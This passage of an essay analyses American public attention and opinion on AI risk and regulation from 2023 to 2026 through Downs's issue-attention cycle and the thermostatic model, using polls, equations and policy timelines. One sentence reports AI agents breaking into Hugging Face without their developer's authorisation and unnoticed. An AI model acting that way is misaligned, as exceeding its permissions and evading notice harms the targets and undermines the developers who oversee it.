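Competition from other issues explains the 2024 decline in attention at least as well as cost does. In Gallup's table, the share of Americans naming an economic problem as the most important one rose from 30% in March 2024 to 44% in September, during a presidential campaign. But prices were not a new subject, so they don't quite have the novelty Downs had in mind.

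How to classify 2026 matters most, because it affects what to expect next. If the public discovered AI risk in 2023, then 2026 is one of the occasional returns of interest that Downs allowed for, and his article gives no reason to expect it to last. Alternatively, 2023 may have belonged to the pre-problem stage, with experts alarmed and most people only curious. The breach at Hugging Face would then resemble the riots that made Americans notice the problems of their cities, and the public would still have to learn what it must give up to slow AI development. The near-empty technology row in Gallup's table favours this second reading, but the rise in concern during 2023 counts against it. Downs's model fits both readings, so it is not much help in understanding 2026.

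Concern about data centres follows the sequence more closely. Alarm spread so fast that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that candidates with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. The Free Press Journal reported that ten states had 41 local measures on restricting construction, and that voters sided with the industry on one of them. A ban or a pause is the kind of quick remedy that Downs expected an alarmed public to seek.

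The costs of moratoriums are already visible. In CBS News polling earlier in 2026, more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. Analysts also expected some projects to move to other states. If Downs is right, enthusiasm for moratoriums should weaken once towns notice the lost revenue. That would be a much clearer test of his third stage than anything in the record on catastrophic risk.

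### Downs's three conditions

Downs's conditions concern who suffers from a problem, who benefits from its causes and whether it is exciting.

AI catastrophe doesn't literally meet Downs's condition that a minority suffers from the problem, because no one has suffered from it yet. But Downs included that condition because most people would then get no daily reminder of the problem, and this is also true of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. His reasoning therefore still implies that attention will fade.

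The immediate harms fit the description better, though they may be spreading too widely to fit it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%. The number who have actually lost a job this way must be smaller. Few people live beside a data centre, but 76% of voters in the NBC poll would oppose one in their community, and CBS found majority opposition in cities, suburbs and rural areas in the states it examined.

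Downs's condition about benefits fits AI well. The research that could lead to a dangerous system also produces tools that a great many people use, and the companies and investors who profit from them are powerful. Downs would have expected these beneficiaries to defend the arrangement. Many do, but in 2026 some of the most powerful asked for restraint. These executives may be sincere, or they may prefer rules they can help to write, and Amodei's essay is compatible with either motive. In both cases the public hears the warning from people with something to lose, a situation that Downs's account of the highway lobby does not cover.

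AI catastrophe clearly fails Downs's condition that a problem not be exciting, since human extinction is more dramatic than poverty or smog. Downs did allow for problems that stop being exciting, and warnings of extinction probably lose force with repetition, especially if nothing happens in between. But there were incidents in 2026, and developers keep releasing new systems that could cause more. A steady supply of incidents would keep attention higher than the model predicts, so a year with few of them would better test whether AI risk can hold attention without them.

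AI catastrophe clearly meets only one of Downs's conditions for an issue to fade from attention, the one about benefits, so by his argument attention should have declined slowly after 2023. But governments lost interest within about fifteen months of the Bletchley summit. Either the absence of daily reminders matters more than his other conditions, or political leaders go through the cycle faster than the public does.

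### Was 2023 a technopanic?

A sceptic can explain the whole sequence without assuming a serious danger. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley call the events of 2023 and early 2024 a "technopanic", which Thierer had earlier defined as an intense public, political and academic response to the arrival or use of a technology. Thierer works at the R Street Institute and Barkley at the Abundance Institute, both think tanks. They argue that once editors notice a panic, each outlet gains by printing a more extreme claim than the last, and the claims spread from British tabloids to respected newspapers. Frightened politicians may then adopt strict rules that prevent useful inventions. They also argue that existential risk takes up most of the attention, leaving too little for other risks.

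They list signs of the panic mentality, including quasi-religious language about godlike machines, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and failure to mention their costs. Their leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

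The account of the media is persuasive and close to Downs's own. But an intense response to a real danger would also meet the definition of a technopanic, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly. The label therefore describes the tone of the debate in 2023 without settling whether the warnings were right.

Later events support the sceptics less than they might have hoped. The strict federal rules they feared did not arrive, and by early 2025 American policy was looser. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without their developer's authorisation, at a scale the developer didn't notice at the time. This is evidence that worries about controlling AI systems were about more than science fiction, although a sceptic can fairly reply that it was a computer-security failure, very far from extinction. The calls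 for restraint in 2026 also fit the list of signs badly. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators has little in common with Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes, although the sceptics might well object to Amodei's call for coordination on the pace of progress.

The claim that talk of extinction crowds out concern about other risks is the easiest to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about AI's benefits. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, the first group should have become less worried about those harms.

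Catastrophic headlines increased participants' fear of catastrophe, but they remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses, according to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release on the study. People seem able to hold both worries at once. The finding also helps to explain the polls of 2026, since a public already more worried about present harms could hear months of warnings about catastrophe and still vote on concerns about data centres.

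The experiments answer only part of the complaint. Reading a few headlines in a survey is different from seeing them for a year. More importantly, Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which has no fixed limit, while Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complained mainly about attention, which does. A newspaper that gives its front page to extinction cannot give the same space to biased hiring software, even if its readers keep worrying about both. Testing for this trade-off would require counting the stories about each risk every month and checking whether one count fell when the other rose.

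## How thermostatic opinion works

The thermostatic model explains why people stop asking for more policy on a problem, rather than why they stop paying attention to it, which is the subject of Downs's cycle. People who think government does too little about a problem ask for more, then ask less insistently once it has acted, just as someone who feels cold turns up the heating and leaves it alone once the room is warm.

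### From a gap to two equations

Wlezien placed people on a scale by how much of a policy they want, and used the person in the middle to represent the public. He assumed only that some people want more than others, not that they have a specific defence budget in mind. *R* = *P*\* − *P* is the gap between the policy people want (*P*\*) and the policy they have (*P*). It is positive when they want more, zero when they are satisfied and negative when they want less.

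Researchers can't calculate this gap directly, because surveys almost never ask how much policy people want, and few respondents could name the right sum for health care. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, a working paper they later developed into a book, therefore replaced *P*\* with things that probably influence it. Their equation for public responsiveness is

*R*ₜ = *a* + β₁*P*ₜ + β₂*W*ₜ + *e*ₜ

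The subscript *t* marks the year, and *W* is the measurable influences on the preferred level, such as hostility to the Soviet Union in the case of defence. The constant *a* sets the starting level, and *e* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The two βs are weights estimated from the data. β₁ is the change in *R* when policy rises by one unit, and it is negative if the public behaves like a thermostat.

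The equation for policy representation runs from opinion to policy:

Δ*P*ₜ = ρ + β₃*R*ₜ₋₁ + β₄*Z*ₜ₋₁ + μₜ

Δ*P* is the change in policy since the year before. The model uses the previous year's relative preference, *R*, because governments settle most of a budget before the year it covers. *Z* stands for other influences, such as which party governs, and β₄ is their weight. ρ is a constant and μ is the unexplained part. If β₃ is positive, policy grows more after years in which the public wanted more. Soroka and Wlezien warned that a positive β₃ doesn't prove politicians were responding to the public, because both may have reacted to something else.

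They also gave a version that multiplies *R* by salience, *S*, which runs from 0, for an issue of no political importance, to 1. If β₃ is 0.5 and *R* is 20, policy rises by 10 units when *S* is 1 but by only 1 unit when *S* is 0.1. A strong wish for more policy therefore has little effect if the issue doesn't matter much to voters.

The model needs both equations because, as Soroka and Wlezien (2009) argue in *The Thermostatic Model*, politicians would have little incentive to do what the public wants if the public never noticed what they did.

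### A worked example

Suppose the public wants a technology regulated at a level of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the current rules are at 40.

| Situation | *P*\* | *P* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Government adds rules | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| A new government cuts them | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Alternative: no policy change, but people come to want more | 70 | 40 | 30 |

In the first three rows, demand for more rules falls by three quarters and then rises to six times that low point, although nobody's view of the technology changes. Anyone who tracked only demand might report that the public had lost interest and then become alarmed.

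The last row has the same *R* as the row above it, but for a different reason. A poll question about whether government does too little couldn't distinguish the two cases without a record of how policy changed.

The two equations together also imply that demand for policy can weaken because government is meeting it. If government closes half of the previous year's gap each year and nothing else changes, an *R* of 20 falls to 10, then 5, then 2.5. In practice, the gap has closed more slowly. Wlezien found that American spending preferences became more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s, which he took as a sign that policymakers were responding only partly to what the public wanted.

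Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, worked out the same effect for a whole electorate. In their example, a third of voters want more government than even the Democrats provide, a third want less than even the Republicans do, and a third want something in between. The share asking for more government is 33% under a Democratic president and rises to 67% under a Republican, because the middle group joins the first. All of the change comes from voters whose preferred level of policy lies between the two parties, so it should be smaller when there are few such voters or when the parties govern similarly.

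### What the model needs

People can't react to a policy change they haven't noticed. Wlezien found that opinion responded to appropriations, Congress's decisions to provide money, and not separately to the spending that followed. People were reacting before most of the money was spent, so they must have learned about the decisions from the news or politicians.

In a 2022 Niskanen Center interview, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?*, the model's two main developers, Soroka and Wlezien, report that television and newspapers give a good signal of the direction of national policy and that the public as a whole responds to it. Wlezien's earlier results partly support this. People at all levels of education responded similarly to defence appropriations, but better-educated people responded more to social spending.

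The signal is less clear when several governments share responsibility. Soroka (2017) emphasised federalism because someone who hears that one level of government has cut a programme and another has expanded it may not know whether there is now more policy or less. The public may also not respond to small changes. Neuner et al. (2019) recall an older account by the political scientist James Stimson, in which opinion reacts once government leaves the public's "zone of acquiescence".

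Soroka and Wlezien expected the public to respond to visible policy only on issues people care about enough to follow. They expected politicians to neglect public preferences on other issues.

The survey question has to ask whether people want more or less of a policy. The usual American question, from the General Social Survey, asks whether "we" are spending too much, too little or about the right amount. Researchers subtract the "too much" share from the "too little" share to get net support. If 50% say too little and 20% say too much, net support is +30. This measure is rough because between a quarter and a half of Wlezien's respondents chose "about the right amount", which hides people who were close to wanting a change.

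### Estimates by policy area and country

Wlezien found the strongest response on defence. In data for 1977 to 1991, a 1% real increase in appropriations lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points. The estimate was still about 2.5 points without 1981 and 1982, so the military build-up of the early 1980s did not produce this result on its own.

His five social areas were big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. Welfare was the only one where people responded reliably to appropriations for the programme itself. They did respond to total appropriations across the five areas, but a 1% increase lowered net support in each area by only 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the effect for defence. People may know that a president cut "social programs" without knowing which ones. The response was weak or absent on crime, foreign aid and space exploration.

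The public's preferred level of policy also changed. Wlezien's estimates imply that, other things being equal, Americans wanted real spending to grow by about 4% a year on defence and 8% a year on social programmes, so a budget that only kept pace with inflation would have left them increasingly dissatisfied. Support for social spending fell when hostility to the Soviet Union raised the preferred level of defence spending, but a greater wish for social spending did not reduce support for defence spending.

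Soroka and Wlezien extended the work to Britain and Canada. The table shows their results for how the public responded to spending in each area. "Clear" means a negative effect that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, "weak" means a less certain negative effect, and a dash means they had no estimate.

| Policy area | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Clear | Clear | Weak |
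| Health | Clear | Clear | None |
| Education | Clear | Clear | None |
| Welfare | Clear | – | Clear |
| Environment | Clear | – | Clear |
| Roads or transport | – | Weak | None |
| Big cities | Clear | – | – |

The British reacted most strongly. A 4% increase in British defence spending lowered net support by 15 points, while a 3.3% increase in the United States lowered it by about 2. The real difference is probably smaller, because the American estimate covers only the immediate effect and roughly doubles if one uses appropriations instead of money spent. The Canadian result for defence is fragile, since it has the wrong sign in one version of the model.

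Soroka and Wlezien had predicted this order of countries from differences in federalism. Britain was highly centralised, whereas Canadian provinces ran most of the major social programmes. But three countries are too few to establish the cause, and each series had only 14 to 26 yearly observations, some of which Soroka and Wlezien interpolated.

The many "clear" entries for the United States also make Americans look better informed than they were. Spending on different social programmes tends to rise and fall together, so a response to the total can look like a response to each part. When Soroka and Wlezien separated the two, they found that Americans' preferences on education and the environment responded to overall social spending, while their preferences on welfare responded to welfare spending itself. Canadians' preferences on health and education, which had seemed not to respond at all,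 responded to the overall level. British preferences responded to spending on health and education specifically.

### Issues that trend or drift

All these estimates come from government spending, which suits the model well. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) studied a wider set of American issues, using 27 opinion series that each cover at least 40 years. They sorted the issues into three kinds.

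On partisan issues, such as taxes, health care and the size of government, opinion becomes more liberal under Republican presidents and more conservative under Democratic ones, and over fifty years it ends up roughly where it started. On nonpartisan issues, such as national parks and the space programme, the two parties pursue much the same policies in office. Voters therefore can't infer anything about policy on these issues from a change of president, and opinion stays level or drifts without following elections.

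Atkinson and colleagues call the remaining kind cultural shifts. Their examples are equal rights for Black Americans, women and gay people. Support for these rights grew for decades under presidents of both parties, because individuals changed their minds and younger generations replaced older ones. In the equations, *P*\* itself moved. Any claim of a revival has to distinguish a rise in *P*\* from a reaction to a policy cut, because restoring the old policy ends the reaction but leaves people dissatisfied if *P*\* has risen.

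In the earlier paper by the same four researchers, Coggins and colleagues tested for thermostatic movement by taking the yearly change in liberal opinion on an issue, reversing its sign under Republican presidents and averaging the results. A negative average means that opinion tends to move away from the president's party. Of 21 partisan series, 20 had a negative average, and about half of the 21 were statistically significant. Opinion on health, for example, moved away from the president's party by about half a point a year. None of the ten series on issues that occasionally or never divide the parties moved significantly against the president. One of the ten, science and technology, moved towards the president's party, if anything. The three equality series showed no significant response to party control.

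The 20 out of 21 result is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the series overlap, such as health and health care reform, or the economy, inflation and unemployment, so they are far from 21 independent tests. The presidency also changed parties only eight times between 1953 and 2009. On guns and the environment, both familiar subjects of party conflict, the averages were negative but could easily have arisen by chance. Coggins and colleagues acknowledged that they had classified the issues partly by judgement, and they described their results more as illustrations of a pattern than as formal tests.

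Question wording doesn't explain the differences between the kinds of opinion. Survey questions about aid to cities and space exploration used the "too much or too little" form, yet opinion on them didn't behave like a thermostat. Many of the questions on equality were also about whether people wanted more or less of something, and the answers still followed a trend over time.

An issue can also change from one kind to another. Race is one of Atkinson and colleagues' main examples of a cultural shift, but Democracy Fund's report *Pushed and Pulled* suggests that American opinion on race and immigration may have begun to shift against the party in the White House. If the report is right, Atkinson and colleagues' categories describe how parties and voters treated an issue in a given period, and a new issue may not fit any of them yet.

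### Policy or party?

Researchers disagree about what people are reacting to. Wlezien's original account assumes that the public learns, at least roughly, what government has done. Atkinson and colleagues find it odd that the model works so well on this assumption, because most research on public opinion has found that people pay little attention to policy. They propose an "implied thermostat" that requires much less knowledge. People know that Democrats generally expand government and Republicans generally restrain it, so they can infer what government has done from who is president.

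Their best example is President Obama's health care law. Its central requirement, that people buy insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the plan resembled one that the Republican Mitt Romney had promoted in Massachusetts. The public still saw the law as decidedly liberal, because a Democratic president had championed it and Democrats had cast nearly all the votes for it. People inferring policy from party could also explain why opinion sometimes moves against a government that has done very little.

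The two accounts also differ on why the public doesn't respond on some issues. Wlezien attributed the weak result on crime to the public's lack of interest in crime spending. Coggins and colleagues reply that crime and Social Security are plainly important, and that people don't respond because the parties have seldom offered clearly different policies. Lack of interest does seem an unlikely explanation for the result on crime. But American policing is mostly a state and local matter, so people may have learned little from federal appropriations about how much was being done.

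Wlezien reported in 1995 that the president's party did not account for the public's response to spending. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) is the most direct recent test, using American opinion on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. Adding the president's party to the model barely reduced the effect of spending, which should have shrunk towards zero if people were really reacting to party. An extra trillion dollars of social spending, in 2012 prices, lowered net support by 24 points without party in the model and by 21 points with it. A Democratic president lowered net support by a further 3 points. Opinion on education didn't respond reliably to spending or the president's party, although the 1995 study had found a response there.

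Both seem to matter. Van Hauwaert and colleagues note that early research found no effect of party but later research found one, which suggests that Americans came to rely on party more over time.

Their result for spending depends heavily on the assumption that GDP is a good stand-in for *P*\*. Social spending and GDP grew almost in step, with a correlation of 0.95, and the effect of each appears only when both are in the model. This is consistent with the thermostatic model if economic growth makes people want more spending. The effect of party is also hard to interpret, because some of it may be a response to policies that don't appear in the budget, such as laws and executive orders.

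The two explanations are hard to separate because presidents usually act as their party's reputation suggests. A Republican president who tightened the rules on an industry would provide a better test. Demand for more rules should then fall if people react to policy, but rise if they react only to party, because they would assume he was loosening the rules.

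## Whether opinion on AI rules has behaved like a thermostat

To test the thermostatic model on AI, researchers need a policy change that people noticed and a survey question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after it. American governments changed AI policy several times between 2023 and 2026, but pollsters rarely repeated their questions. When they did, they mostly asked how people felt about AI rather than whether they wanted more rules.

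### What governments did

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the largest federal step towards regulation. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests, and it told federal agencies to write guidance. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. These are the main changes that the public could have reacted to:

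| Date | What happened | Effect on the amount of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden signs his executive order | More federal regulation |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes it | Less federal regulation |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 against a ten-year pause on state AI laws | No change, but it prevents a large cut |
| September and October 2025 | California makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and passes a separate law on chatbots | More state regulation |
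| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | A threat to state regulation |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs a law on safety plans and incident reports, which takes effect in 2027 | More state regulation, with a delay |
| September 2026 | Trump and six technology executives sign an accord on internal controls and outside audits | Slightly more, if the companies comply |

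The federal government and the states moved in opposite directions on AI regulation, so it is hard to say whether Americans had more of it in 2026 than in 2024. California's law partly overlaps with Biden's order, and most of the leading developers are based in the state. A voter who followed all of this could reasonably think that regulation had increased, but one who knew only that Trump had scrapped Biden's rules would think it had decreased.

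The second impression is probably more common, because the president gets far more news coverage than state legislatures. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that Trump was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In the poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, though some of them were probably giving their opinion of Trump in general.

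### Questions asked in the same words

Comparing differently worded questions can produce a false trend. In September 2026, 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A few weeks later, 57% told an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 18-point gap may overstate any change in opinion, because half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, whereas nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad.

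The longest useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives these percentages for "more concerned than excited", counting independents with the party they lean towards:

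| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

The 2021 question included a short description of AI programs, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), so the comparable results begin in December 2022.

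Quinnipiac University asks people whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Birnbaum reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025, a change too large to be sampling error. The Reuters/Ipsos series began only in March 2026. Its September figure was its highest, but it was 3 points above August's, which is within the margin of error.

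Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the only repeated question that directly measures relative preference. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found in October 2026 that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up 6 points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

The most frequent measurements come from an automated survey described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026). Each day, 11 Americans rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" from −3 to +3. Between April 2024 and May 2026, 8,551 people took part. Average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30. Participants come from an online platform whose members are not representative of the country. The statement is also about development, not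 rules, and someone may want stricter rules because they hope the technology will succeed.

None of these series includes a question about catastrophe. In the ABC poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, but a single poll cannot show a change in opinion. The evidence on thermostatic opinion therefore concerns AI in general, including jobs and data centres.

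### Demand for rules after 2023 and after 2025

If the model is right, Biden's executive order should have reduced demand for more regulation. Two Pew figures seem to fit this prediction, but they come from different questions. In August 2023, 67% of respondents worried that regulation of generative AI, which produces text and images, would not go far enough (Governing 2023). A year later, 58% had the same worry about AI as a whole (Bevan 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). A general question about AI might have given 58% in 2023 as well, so the nine-point difference may not reflect a change in opinion.

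The 2024 question isn't a clean measure of relative preference either. Bevan presents it as a judgement on what the government had already done, but *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far or that it would not go far enough. Someone satisfied with the current rules could therefore still expect future rules to be too weak.

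Pew's concern series covers the right period, and it barely moved between 2023 and 2024. Its one large rise, of 14 points, came between December 2022 and August 2023, before Biden signed his executive order. Dreksler and colleagues cite a repeated survey in which American support for regulation rose from 57% to 66% between 2020 and 2022. The level of policy people want (*P*\*) was probably rising while federal policy hardly changed. It is impossible to tell from these data whether *P*\* would have risen faster without Biden's order.

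The model predicts that demand grew after January 2025. Navigator's 6-point rise fits this prediction, and would be just larger than sampling error if each survey had about 1,000 respondents. But the first survey came eleven months after the revocation, so there is no baseline from Biden's presidency. Between the two surveys, Trump was threatening state laws, but California's law on advanced models came into force. The rise could be a reaction to Trump's policy, a further increase in *P*\*, or both.

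The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a survey question much closer to the standard thermostatic form. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*. The survey covered 1,330 adult citizens, the Miami Herald reported. If Annenberg repeats the question after a large policy change, the result will be more informative than most existing evidence.

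Using daily data, Jones estimated that support for AI development rose until about 18 April 2025 and then began to fall by roughly one point a year. The estimated date has a standard error of 19 days, which puts the turn between the middle of March and late May, about two to four months after the revocation. The public could have been reacting to the revocation if it learned of it slowly. But Trump also announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, which made many people gloomier about the economy, and a single turning point can be matched to almost any event near it. Jones calls the analysis speculative.

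### Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions

In Wlezien's original model, if everybody sees the same cut in policy, demand should rise equally in both parties. The model therefore does not imply that Democrats should react more strongly than Republicans to a Republican president. In Coggins and colleagues' version, the people who change their answers are those between the two parties, many of them moderates.

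In Pew's series, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats between 2023 and 2026 and fell by 10 among Republicans, which is why the national figure stayed flat. Liberal Democrats accounted for most of the rise, going from 45% to 63%, and concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly. This is close to the reverse of what one would expect from Coggins and colleagues' account, though Pew asked about feelings rather than regulation.

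The two shifts also began at different times. Republican concern fell by 4 points between August 2023 and August 2024, while Biden was president. Democratic concern was the same in both years and then rose after Trump returned to office. Trump's return could therefore explain the rise among Democrats but not the start of the decline among Republicans.

Party affects trust even more clearly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers to the same question in August 2024 and February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

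A differently worded question suggests that this reversal happened quickly. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that by March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats, 54%, trusted the European Union to do so. Trump's administration had been in office for two months and had done little on AI beyond revoking Biden's order and starting work on its own plan, so people in either party were unlikely to be judging a record of regulation.

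Jones found that average support for AI development became higher among Republicans than among Democrats in December 2024, after the election but before Trump took office. No change in AI policy can have caused that, though people may have been anticipating one. He suggests that people support a powerful new technology more when their own party is about to hold power. The exact month is uncertain because there were only about 330 respondents a month across all parties.

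Demand for regulation has divided the parties less than trust has. In Navigator's October survey, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. In May 2026, 83% of Democratic and 77% of Republican voters thought AI rules should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The gap between the parties was 24 points on Annenberg's question and 9 points on Pew's in 2024. Since the gap varies so much with the wording, these surveys can't show whether it has grown. But a majority of Republicans gave the pro-regulation answer every time, including while a Republican president was arguing against regulation.

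### Events, jobs, party leaders and experience

Besides the thermostatic model, the four main explanations for the souring of opinion are trigger events, fear for jobs, cues from political leaders, and people's own experience of AI. Three of these can fit within the model, since a frightening incident or a fear of losing work may raise the level of regulation people want. The question is whether policy had a separate effect.

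The trigger events of 2026 are the easiest to rule out as the original cause. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise ended in March and Jones's series ended in May, both before the break-in at Hugging Face, the Anthropic researcher's resignation and the calls by executives for restraint. These events may have added to the worry later, but there is little evidence that they did. Reuters/Ipsos interviewed people until 20 September, just after the most dramatic weeks, and found only the 3-point rise in negative views.

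Views on the speed of AI development followed a similar pattern. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast when AP-NORC asked a similar question in the last week of September. The questions differ, and Pew offered a "not sure" option that 16% chose, so the comparison could hide a small change, but a large jump in alarm over the summer would probably still have shown up.

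Fear of job losses fits the timing better. In Quinnipiac's survey, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points to 70% over the same period that expected harm rose. Pew found an increase from 64% to 71% between August 2024 and June 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways, and that their views did not closely follow age or party.

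This link does not establish which belief came first. Someone who already dislikes AI may expect it to destroy jobs because of that dislike. The job market also cannot easily explain why the parties moved differently. The share of Democrats expecting fewer jobs rose by 17 points to 75%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 68%. If people were responding only to layoffs or hiring freezes, both parties should have become more pessimistic, unless Democrats work in occupations much more exposed to AI.

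Electricity and water may have become a separate source of opposition. When Jones's respondents explained their answers, the odds that they mentioned water or electricity were about six and a half times higher each year than the year before. In Quinnipiac's survey, 65% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Neither finding has much to do with federal rules on advanced models.

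Cues from political leaders can explain why the parties moved in opposite directions, which is harder to explain by trigger events or job losses. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, a month before Pew recorded the first fall in Republican concern. In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Jones adds that Elon Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats.

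But political leaders have not given their followers consistent cues. The Straits Times names both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, among those demanding federal action. Most Republicans want more regulation, contrary to Trump's position. Cues from leaders seem to have more effect on how people feel about AI and whom they trust with it than on whether they want rules.

The executives' calls for a slowdown were another set of cues. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed this news and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. No earlier poll used the same wording, so nobody knows how many of that 55% held this view before Amodei's essay.

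The evidence on direct experience is mixed. Pew found that chatbot use rose from about a third of adults in 2024 to about half in February 2026, although the question changed slightly. If familiarity reassured people, national concern should have fallen, but it did not. People's experiences with chatbots also do not seem bad enough to have made opinion more negative. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it.

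People under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, and concern about AI has grown most among the youngest adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that concern among people under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. The share of under-30s who expect job losses also rose by 12 points, and many of them are looking for their first job. Their worry could come from using AI, from competing with it for work, or from what they read about it.

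Young adults' answers show why concern is a poor substitute for relative preference. Fox News found that 69% of voters under 30 thought federal AI regulation was urgent, against 84% of those aged 65 and over, but Pew found the two age groups almost equally concerned. A rise in concern among young adults therefore doesn't guarantee an equal rise in demand for rules, perhaps because they distrust the government or depend more on the tools.

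These data show that the events of summer 2026 did not start the souring of opinion, and that AI policy did not cause Republicans to become more positive about AI development than Democrats before Trump took office. They also count against a version of the model in which both parties grow more worried whenever government cuts regulation, because Republican concern fell. They cannot exclude a thermostatic response in demand for regulation itself, because Navigator's series has only two known readings, both from Trump's presidency, and researchers had far more for spending.

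### Whether strong rules would reduce demand

No strong federal law on AI had passed by the end of 2026, so the model's most useful prediction, that such a law would reduce demand for more regulation, is still untested. There are signs that rules well short of a ban could satisfy most Americans. The CBS News poll of September 2026 found that most wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely, because most thought the country had to compete with China and expected medical and scientific benefits.

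People also have to believe that a law has changed something. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. People who expect a law to fail may not count it as more regulation, in which case their demand for regulation wouldn't fall. Navigator found that the public most trusts independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. A law that gave such experts real powers might therefore reduce demand more than an equally strict one that relied on a federal department.

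In the accord of September 2026, a Republican president added a form of oversight, which allowed a weak test of whether people react to policy or to party. Navigator's survey, published three weeks later, still found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats wanted more regulation. But the accord was new and voluntary, and many respondents may not have heard of it, so the result does not show that a binding law would have no effect on opinion.

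State laws could provide a better test before Congress acts. A pollster could ask people in New York and in a state without a similar law whether they want more AI regulation, less or about the same, then repeat the question after New York's law takes effect in 2027. If demand for regulation fell only in New York, while concern and expected job losses changed equally in both states, the most likely explanation would be that people were responding to the law. The effect might be small, since few people follow what their state requires of AI developers.

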